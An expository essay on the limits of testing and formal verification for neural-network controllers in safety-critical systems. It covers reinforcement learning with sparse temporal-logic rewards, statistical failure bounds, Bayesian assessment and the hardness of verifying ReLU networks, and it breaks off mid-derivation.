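# Formal guarantees for learned controllers in safety-critical systems, and what sparse rewards do to them

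## Learned controllers and the kinds of assurance asked of them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include aircraft, radiotherapy machines and, according to Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, autonomous vehicles and robots. Such a system usually contains a controller, which determines from moment to moment what the machine should do next. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations, but researchers now also train them, usually as neural networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that these learned controllers are increasingly used in vehicles, robot arms and power systems. Learned controllers often do very well in trials, but Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough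 where lives are at stake. Engineers also want formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the controller has the properties it needs.

### The closed loop, and a short proof

A controller works in a closed loop with the system it steers. Sensors measure the state of the system, meaning the quantities that matter for what happens next, such as position and speed. The controller maps the state to an action, the action changes the state, and the sensors measure again. If f describes how the physical system responds to an action u in state x, and π is the controller, then the closed loop is

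x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Stability and safety are properties of this combination. The same controller may be harmless on one vehicle and dangerous on another with weaker brakes, so calling a controller safe means little without specifying f.

For a classical controller the proof can be very short. Take a craft that drifts off course, and let x(t) be its distance in metres from the intended line. The simplest model, which UC Berkeley (2020) uses to introduce stability, has a single state variable:

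x(t+1) = λx(t) + bu(t),

where λ and b are constants. Suppose λ = 1.1 and b = 1. Left alone, the error grows by a tenth at each step, and one metre becomes 117 metres after fifty steps. Now let the controller apply a correction proportional to the error, u(t) = kx(t). Substituting gives x(t+1) = (λ + bk)x(t), and therefore

x(t) = (λ + bk)ᵗ x(0).

The error shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when |λ + bk| < 1. With k = −0.6, the factor is 0.5, so the error halves at each step.

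That proves stability for infinitely many starting errors and all future time, without any trials. With several state variables, the constants become matrices A, B and K, and the eigenvalues of A + BK must all have modulus below 1. The lecture notes *Control System Theory* show that a suitable K exists whenever the pair (A, B) is controllable, which roughly means that some sequence of actions can bring the system to any state.

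The calculation also shows how much error in the model the controller can tolerate. With the same k and b, the craft stays stable for any true λ between −0.4 and 1.6. But the model leaves out any limit on the rudder. If the rudder cannot deliver a correction larger than 1, an error of 12 metres becomes 1.1 × 12 − 1 = 12.2 metres at the next step and keeps growing. The algebra is still correct, but only for a craft whose rudder can make the larger corrections the model assumes.

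### How training produces a controller

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. A controller in this setting is called a policy, and it maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

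A rover moves on a five-by-five grid. Station A is in the top left corner, station B is in the bottom right, and the centre cell is a trap that the rover cannot leave. The rover starts at A and must visit both stations again and again. It has four actions, one for each compass direction. Each move goes in the direction the policy chooses with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. A move into the outer wall leaves the rover in place. The cells, actions and probabilities form an MDP.

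The learner tries to maximise reward, a number it receives after each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the total is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. At γ = 0.9, a reward eight steps away is multiplied by 0.43, and a reward a hundred steps away by less than 0.00003.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to work from experience. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, describe the most common method for finite MDPs, Q-learning. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each step to a new state s′, it corrects one entry:

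Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ[R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where μ is a step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Under mild conditions on μ the table converges to the true values, provided that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A real vehicle has a continuum of positions and speeds, which no table can hold, so a neural network takes the table's place and interpolates between the states that the learner has visited. The convergence result for the table does not carry over to the network.

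A dense reward gives the learner something at almost every step; the rover might receive a little for each move that brings it closer to the next station. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere; the rover might receive 1 for reaching B after A, and nothing otherwise. The dense reward is easier to learn from, but it builds in the designer's guess about good routes, and a rover rewarded for approaching B may learn to cut close to the trap. The sparse reward stays nearer to what the designer wants, but learning from it is slow to start. If the table starts at zero and no reward has arrived, the correction is μ[0 + γ·0 − 0] = 0, so nothing changes until the rover reaches B by luck. A rover that moves at random gets from A to B in the minimum of eight moves about once in 1,900 attempts, though it can also succeed by a longer route if it avoids the trap. With 25 cells this takes a computer very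 little time, but the odds worsen quickly as the state space grows and the task gets longer.

### Tests, process and proof

After a controller has been trained, someone has to decide whether it may go into service. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for the argument for any critical software to combine evidence from tests, the development process and analysis, the most rigorous form of which is proof. These kinds of evidence differ in what they cover and what they assume.

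Tests exercise the real machine, including everything that a model leaves out, so a National Research Council committee wanted extensive testing even of software proved correct. With enough independent runs, testers can also bound the probability of failure at a stated level of confidence. This is statistical assurance. It takes very many runs to establish very low failure rates, and it assumes that the test conditions resemble those of service. The committee gave the example of a protection system that is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands, on the assumption that the plant will call on it at most ten times a year. That works out to one failure a century. If the plant calls on it a thousand times a year, the system will fail about once a year, even though its failure rate per demand is the same as in the tests.

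Evidence about process covers the people who develop the software and the procedure they follow, including reviews, records and version control. Some of it is indispensable, because without it nobody can show that the vehicle runs the software the engineers tested. But trusting the software on the basis of this evidence assumes that good practice reliably produces good software, and the committee found the correlation too weak to support that assumption. Certification standards rely heavily on procedure, but the committee saw no scientific basis for inferring extremely low failure rates from compliance with a demanding procedure.

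Proof gives analytical assurance, meaning that the requirement holds in every case the model allows, including cases nobody thought to test. A controller that reads six sensors, each with a thousand possible values, has 10¹⁸ possible input combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need over 30,000 years to test them all. Testers also cannot safely infer how a program will behave on inputs between those they have tried. The National Research Council contrasted software with physical structures on this point. A beam that holds at one load and at a slightly higher one will hold at the loads in between, whereas a program can branch to quite different behaviour on neighbouring inputs.

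A proof assumes that the model fits the world and that the requirement is the right one. The National Research Council gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression, which was supposed to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The accident killed a pilot and injured more than fifty people. The software had met its specification, so a proof of conformity would have succeeded. But the requirement that mattered was to block reverse thrust only in flight, and this follows from the specification only if an aircraft with uncompressed gear is always airborne.

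This gap between model and world can be harder to close when components are learned. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that an autonomous vehicle calculates its behaviour from an internal model of its surroundings, which a machine-learned perception system builds. In their view, nobody can assure that this model is accurate. A proof that the controller brakes for every obstacle in the model does not protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed.

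### Why a neural network resists the short proof

The linear controller above has one adjustable number, k, and the algebra shows how it affects the closed loop. Li and colleagues introduce their verification software with a toy network that has one input, two layers of sixteen units and one output, and even this network has 321 adjustable numbers. Training sets them all together, and an engineer cannot tell what any one of them means. The engineer also cannot reduce the closed loop to a single factor and compare it with 1, because the network is nonlinear.

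Even when conventional software is too complicated for a short calculation, engineers can specify what each part should do, reviewers can check the parts against those specifications, and a proof of the whole can build on proofs about the parts. The individual units of a trained network have no written requirements for a reviewer to check, so process evidence and piecewise proof provide much less assurance. The network's function is continuous, like a physical response, but ordinary training does not limit how steeply the output can change between two tested states.

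Researchers have developed other ways to prove properties of neural networks. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, February 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning. Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies used a wide range of techniques, but that these were persistently hard to scale to large models and had been little tested in the real world.

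### Writing a requirement down

A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Stable" is enough for the drifting craft, but the rover's task has an order and a repetition in it, and linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both. An LTL formula starts from basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the rover is at A". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time:

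- G p, "always p": p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- X p, "next p": p holds at the following step.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate some standard control exercises. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up. Swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up: from some moment on, the pendulum is always up. In the opposite order the operators express repetition, since G F a says that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead. With t for "the rover is in the trap", the rover's requirement is

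G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬t.

The last clause is redundant, because a rover in the trap will never reach a station again, but it makes the safety condition explicit.

Some requirements have a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide them, such as "the rover stays out of the trap for the next thousand steps". Others have an infinite horizon. A single fall refutes "never enter the trap", but no number of safe steps can confirm it. Reaching B confirms "eventually reach B", but no amount of failure so far can refute it, because the rover might still succeed later. Given only the formula, no finite record can confirm or refute "visit A again and again".

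Whether a controller satisfies such a formula also depends on the kind of model. Yin and colleagues distinguish models in which each action has one result, so that a single run must satisfy the formula, from models that list several possible results without probabilities, where every possible run must satisfy it. In an MDP, the natural measure is the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run of the closed loop satisfies the formula. A typical guarantee is that this probability is at least 1 − ε for some small ε. Hasanbeig and colleagues define a policy as satisfying a formula whenever the probability is above zero. No aviation authority would accept that standard, but their method aims for the highest probability available.

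Two policies for the rover show how much an infinite horizon can affect the satisfaction probability. The first sends the rover clockwise around the edge of the grid and straight back out whenever a slip pushes it inwards. Slips only go sideways, so the rover never enters the trap, and the satisfaction probability is exactly 1. The second also tours the stations, but each tour takes the rover east through the cell directly above the trap, where a slip to the right is fatal. The rover survives each crossing with probability 0.95 and twenty crossings with probability 0.36. Over an unlimited run it is certain to fall in, so the satisfaction probability is 0. If the ground were firmer, with a fatal slip only once in 10,000 crossings, a test of a thousand crossings would end without a fall nine times out of ten, but the satisfaction probability would still be 0.

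### Two questions

In what Yin and colleagues call the verification problem, the learned controller is already fixed, and the task is to prove the closed loop safe by checking the controller against the formula. The network's size and opacity make this difficult, and the result can be no more reliable than the model of the physical system.

Training on a logical requirement might itself supply the guarantee. This would be a learning version of what Yin and colleagues call synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller that is correct by design. Hasanbeig and colleagues turn an LTL formula into a reward and prove that, in a finite MDP, maximising that reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. They also estimate this probability during training, and call the resulting policy certified. For continuous state spaces, they acknowledge that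 such guarantees are not possible in general and rely on experiments. Yang and colleagues doubt the guarantee even in the finite case when training has to stop after a finite number of steps. There is also a practical obstacle, because a reward derived from a formula tends to arrive only when the rover completes some part of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (2021) identifies these sparse rewards as a problem its method must overcome for the policy to learn the task well.

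## What testing can establish about rare failures

An engineer who can prove nothing about a neural network can still run it many times and count the failures. The method works for a network of any size and needs no access to its weights. Testers can show with relatively few runs that a controller fails less than once in a thousand trials, but aviation requires rates a million times lower, which take far more runs to establish.

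### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a controller fails in each trial with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen such a record can rule out every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the solution is p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the controller's failure rate is below one in a thousand trials.

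*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this confidence level means a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that this system is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

Civil aviation has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the target excluded software faults, and they think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks. Such a low target seems reasonable because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years,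 and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The 10% figure implies that the whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in its 30 years, so even a service record with no failures would be thirty times too short.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this arithmetic and found none for fast real-time systems. They treat the software as a black box that fails on each input with the same small probability. Their example system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait for three failures to distinguish it from a system ten times as likely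 to fail, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, that would take about 342 years.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The shortest estimate for any of the six programs was 45,000 years.

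Testing uncovers the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show the effect in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's mean time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new mean, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing than the one before.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But somebody has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. A long test without coincident failures proves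 little, because if versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely pass without one. Anyone who hoped to reach 10⁻⁹ by letting several trained networks vote would face the same problem, especially if the networks had learned from the same data.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing would be enough for their ten-hour requirement. Testing a flight controller can't be sped up this way because it processes ten or more inputs a second.

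### Self-driving cars

Cars have a less demanding benchmark, because human drivers have so many accidents. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

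Real fleets will have fatal accidents, so testing them would take many more miles than a failure-free test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, or two months. Road testing can therefore settle some safety questions about cars, but not their death rate.

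The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called it silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover the 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to be allowed into mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass operation. Strigini's reply seems right, because Jones's test would expose the public to the risk it is supposed to measure, even though his arithmetic is sound.

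### What sampling does well

Many useful questions about a controller do not involve one-in-a-billion events. An engineer may simply want to know how often a trained policy completes its task within a thousand steps. Here each run ends with a verdict, so the engineer can estimate the satisfaction probability p by the fraction p̂ of runs that satisfy the formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for n independent runs:

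P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires ε = 0.01 and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. At one second per run, a single computer finishes in just over five hours. The number of runs does not depend on the number of weights in the network or states in the model.

For the rover that passes directly above the trap, 18,400 runs of twenty crossings each would put its chance of surviving all twenty between about 0.35 and 0.37, but they would not show that it is certain to fall in eventually. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. For very rare failures, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound, about 0.00016 after 18,400 runs without any failure.

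Statistical model checking automates this procedure. A program simulates the closed loop from randomly drawn starting states, checks each trajectory against the formula, and computes a bound from the number that satisfy it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) used a closely related method on a small mobile robot that had to turn a prescribed way whenever a collision threatened. They wrote the rule in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but handles continuous quantities and real time, and gave each run a score that was negative if the robot broke the rule.

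Krasowski and colleagues began with a hand-designed controller and added small random disturbances to its commands. The worst of 50 runs had a positive score, meaning it obeyed the rule. If more than 5% of all possible runs scored below that worst one, the chance of missing them in 50 draws would be at most 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. So at least 95% of runs obey the rule, with 92.3% confidence. The researchers then trained a policy to choose the disturbances so that the robot would reach the goal faster. This policy mostly chose disturbances near the edge of the permitted range, which random draws would rarely do step after step. They therefore repeated the test on the trained policy, and it passed with the same bound. This bound is modest, since a robot that broke the rule in one run out of 25 would also satisfy it.

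Conformal prediction instead bounds how bad the next run is likely to be. Suppose an engineer has measured how far the vehicle strayed from its planned path in each of 99 calibration runs. If the next run is of the same kind, its deviation is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded deviations. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of deviations.

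The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally probable. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, observe that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this assumption. For instance, if the engineer uses the measured deviations to make the vehicle drive closer to obstacles, the next run no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Adaptive versions of the method relax the assumption, but Nath and colleagues point out that these versions guarantee the right coverage only on average over a long period. The method doesn't make rare failures easier to bound, either. Even if the engineer takes the largest of n recorded deviations as the bound, the next run has a chance of up to 1/(n + 1) of exceeding it, so a level of 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion runs.

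### Searching for rare failures

In a simulator, testers can make the events that lead to a failure more frequent and correct the estimate afterwards, which is called importance sampling. Suppose that the rover falls into the trap only if it slips on three moves in a row, and that each slip has a probability of 0.01. A fall then has a probability of one in a million. If the tester raises the slip probability to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a fall. The tester corrects for this by counting each fall as (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, instead of 1, and the average over all runs is again one in a million.

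A thousand of these runs give an estimate of the failure probability with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million runs for the same precision.

The tester in this example knew that slips were the danger. When the danger is unknown, adaptive methods can search for it. In the cross-entropy method, the tester picks the runs that came closest to failure, shifts the sampling towards the conditions in those runs, and repeats. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list both methods among the ways to expose self-driving cars to rare dangerous scenarios sooner, and note that such approaches typically need a validated simulation model or very detailed data.

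In the rover example, if the true slip probability is 0.02 instead of 0.01, falls are eight times as frequent as the estimate. Now suppose that a sensor fault causes ten times as many falls as the slips do, and that the tester left the fault at its natural frequency. A thousand runs will probably contain no instances of the fault, so the estimate will be far too low even though its standard error is small. These methods are therefore more trustworthy for finding failures than for certifying that failures are rare. Engineers can investigate a failure found in simulation, however unlikely it was.

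### What breaks the bounds

Each of these bounds applies to one fixed controller under the conditions of the test, and assumes that the trials are independent. In practice, the controller may be changed after testing, the operating conditions may differ from the test conditions, and the trials may be correlated.

Trials are often dependent. A self-driving car makes many decisions a second, and neighbouring decisions concern nearly the same scene. If decisions succeed or fail together in blocks of a hundred, a log of a million decisions contains only 10,000 independent trials. The 3/n bound on the failure rate should then use n = 10,000, which makes it a hundred times weaker. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative bounds that allow for correlated outcomes, so a test with dependent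 trials can still be useful if assessors account for the dependence.

Operating conditions change. If a car fails only on ice, and ice makes up 1% of test miles but 20% of miles in service, the car will fail twenty times as often per mile in service as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software.

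Retraining produces a different controller. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited harm, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Engineers can at least see which lines have changed in conventional software, whereas retraining can alter every weight in a network. The count of failure-free trials therefore goes back to zero unless there is a further argument that the earlier trials still apply.

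Simulators leave things out, and this matters more now than when Butler and Finelli wrote, because large computers can simulate 3 billion hours. Ten thousand simulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, would need about four months. Waymo alone had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. If one version of the software had driven all those miles in a perfect simulator without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would have put its death rate some 36 times below that of human drivers. But if the simulator omits a single hazard that causes a death once in a million hours, 3 billion simulated hours without a death will suggest a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour when the true rate is at least a thousand times higher. More computing power doesn't give anybody a way to check a simulator against events too rare to observe.

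Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

### Prior evidence and partial proofs

By the time a road test begins, engineers have simulated the vehicle, reviewed its design and perhaps proved some of its parts correct. Ignoring this evidence seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much road testing the evidence can save.

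Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver." Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In a test without deaths, this amounts to comparing a car that just meets the design goal, with a death rate of ε per mile, and a car slightly worse than the required rate p. Each mile without a death slightly favours the better car, and n such miles multiply the odds in its favour by about e^(n(p − ε)).

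The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test only has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1. For the human death rate, this takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing required, but a sceptical assessor may need more testing than the classical calculation suggests.

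For aviation, the saving is far too small to make testing practical. With 90% prior confidence that a controller fails at most once in 100 billion hours, the same formula gives about 750 million hours of testing for a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That is 86,000 years for one aircraft instead of 340,000. A feasible test of 10,000 hours would multiply the odds in the controller's favor by only 1.00001, so practically all of the final confidence would come from the prior.

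The saving is also easily lost. After a single death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.1 deaths per billion miles, more than three times as many as one who starts from a uniform prior. This is because a death is very surprising if the car is as safe as the assessor believed. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They find that if the log records only that the monitor failed once, further failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log records which kind of failure it was, a sceptic may object that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. No amount of later success will answer this objection unless the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure. An assessor who works from the less detailed log may therefore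 be too optimistic, even while trying to be cautious.

Updates and new locations also remove much of the benefit. Suppose the company releases a new version after a car has driven its 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is certain the new version is at least as safe needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, another 170 million, well over twice the original test. The same figures apply to moving the car to another city.

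Much depends, then, on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means because they need no machine learning. An assessor could then check how many similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini doubt the value of this kind of track record. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Someone would also have to confirm that each of those ten systems had achieved ultra-high reliability, which nobody can do in a reasonable time.

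A partial proof might also help by replacing one impossible test with two that engineers could run. Suppose they prove that an accident can happen only if the main controller fails and an independent monitor then fails to step in. A controller that fails once in 100,000 hours and a monitor that misses one failure in 10,000 would together give an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, testing would take 300,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 demands for the monitor. The monitor's failure rate is plausible, since Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines allowed engineers to assume a failure probability as low as one in 10,000 demands, but no lower, for safety-critical software.

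The 30,000 demands must represent situations in which the main controller really fails, and these may also be the situations that are hard for the monitor. At one genuine failure every 100,000 hours, collecting 30,000 of them would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Engineers can stage the failures instead, but then the guarantee depends on staged failures being as hard to handle as real ones.

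## Mathematical obstacles to proving a neural controller safe

A proof would cover the rare cases that no feasible test can reach. Trained networks are too complicated to analyse by hand, so engineers use a program called a verifier. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. A verifier can be both sound and complete for a network on its own, though it may take too long to be practical. When the network controls a machine indefinitely, no verifier can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every system.

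### Units that are on or off

Most verification research concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on in the first case and off in the second. A very small controller of this kind has two units:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, only the first unit is on, and when x is negative, only the second is. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the network implements the drifting craft's proportional controller with k = −0.5.

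Suppose a verifier has to prove that u never exceeds 0.5 while x lies between −1 and 1. It can check each combination of units being on or off. Within each combination, the network is a linear function and the conditions on x are linear inequalities, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. With only the first unit on, x is positive and u is negative. With only the second on, x is negative and u is at most 0.5. The other two combinations occur only at x = 0, where u = 0, so the bound holds in every case.

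Each ReLU has two cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an unmanned aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Reluplex*. The 45 networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one.

### Why no method is fast on every network

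Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, although a cleverer method might avoid most of the cases. If such an input exists, it is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that answered the question quickly for every network would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

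The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the solver has to choose true or false for each of many letters so that a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" all hold. Let true be 1 and false be 0, so that "not C" is 1 − C. If the three parts of a condition have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. A network that adds up this expression over all m conditions can output m only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who can verify networks quickly can therefore solve the puzzles quickly.

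The published proof was flawed because the network also accepts fractions. If every letter is 0.5, the three parts of each condition add up to 1.5, and the network counts every condition as satisfied even if the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues had added units to exclude fractions, but *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these units let through every value between 0 and 1. The paper repaired the proof and extended the result to much simpler networks. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

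Networks with few inputs are easier to verify. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane. Fifty lines cut the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so a verifier needs to check at most 1,276 cases instead of 2⁵⁰. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound on the order of n^(hd) regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units. For five inputs and six hidden layers of fifty units, about the size of the collision-avoidance networks, that is 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹. They also prove that going through the regions is essentially the best possible general method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Even with a single input, verification is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

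Verification can remain hard even when a little random noise is added to a network's weights, so the hard cases do not depend on exact weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no verifier can be fast on average for every network after noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and constant. The proof starts from puzzles that are either fully solvable or leave at least a tenth of their m conditions unsatisfied, whatever the choice of letters. The corresponding networks clear or miss the safety threshold by at least m/60. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than this margin, so the chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

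### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern the worst network of each size, which training might never produce, so none of them implies that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks.

The collision-avoidance networks were much easier to verify than the count of 2³⁰⁰ suggests. The Reluplex algorithm treats the whole network as a system of linear constraints and temporarily lets some ReLUs have impossible outputs. It repairs these one at a time, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Fixing a unit as on or off narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about a tenth of the units, each remaining unit could only be on or only be off. The nested splits never went more than about 69 deep.

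But running times were unpredictable. Proving that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead took about five minutes per network. Checking one property of a single network took fifty hours, although the networks were the same size. Five other attempts ran out of time without proving or refuting the property being checked. In practice, the hardness results mean that nobody can promise in advance that a verifier will finish.

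A verifier can avoid the hardness result by giving up completeness. It then computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs but may be too wide, so it sometimes returns "unknown" for a safe network. This is often good enough for a single pass through a network. In a closed loop, however, the excess width at one step feeds into the next.

### How errors compound in the loop

Let the two-unit controller steer the simplest possible plant, the physical system under control:

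x′ = x + u,

where x′ is the next state. Since u = −0.5x, the state halves at each step. From anywhere in [−1, 1], the craft is within 0.5 of the line after one step and within about 0.001 after ten.

Plain interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. For x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the intervals for x and u gives [−1.5, 1.5] for x′. The interval grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps.

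Every interval in this calculation is correct, and the one for u is exact. The error comes from adding the intervals, which allows x = 1 to occur together with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs −0.5 whenever x = 1. A perfect verifier for the network alone would not remove this error. A tool must track how the control depends on the state to remove it.

Linear bounds do this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below 0.5x + 0.5 and above αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Doing the same for ReLU(−x) and substituting both into x′ = x + u gives

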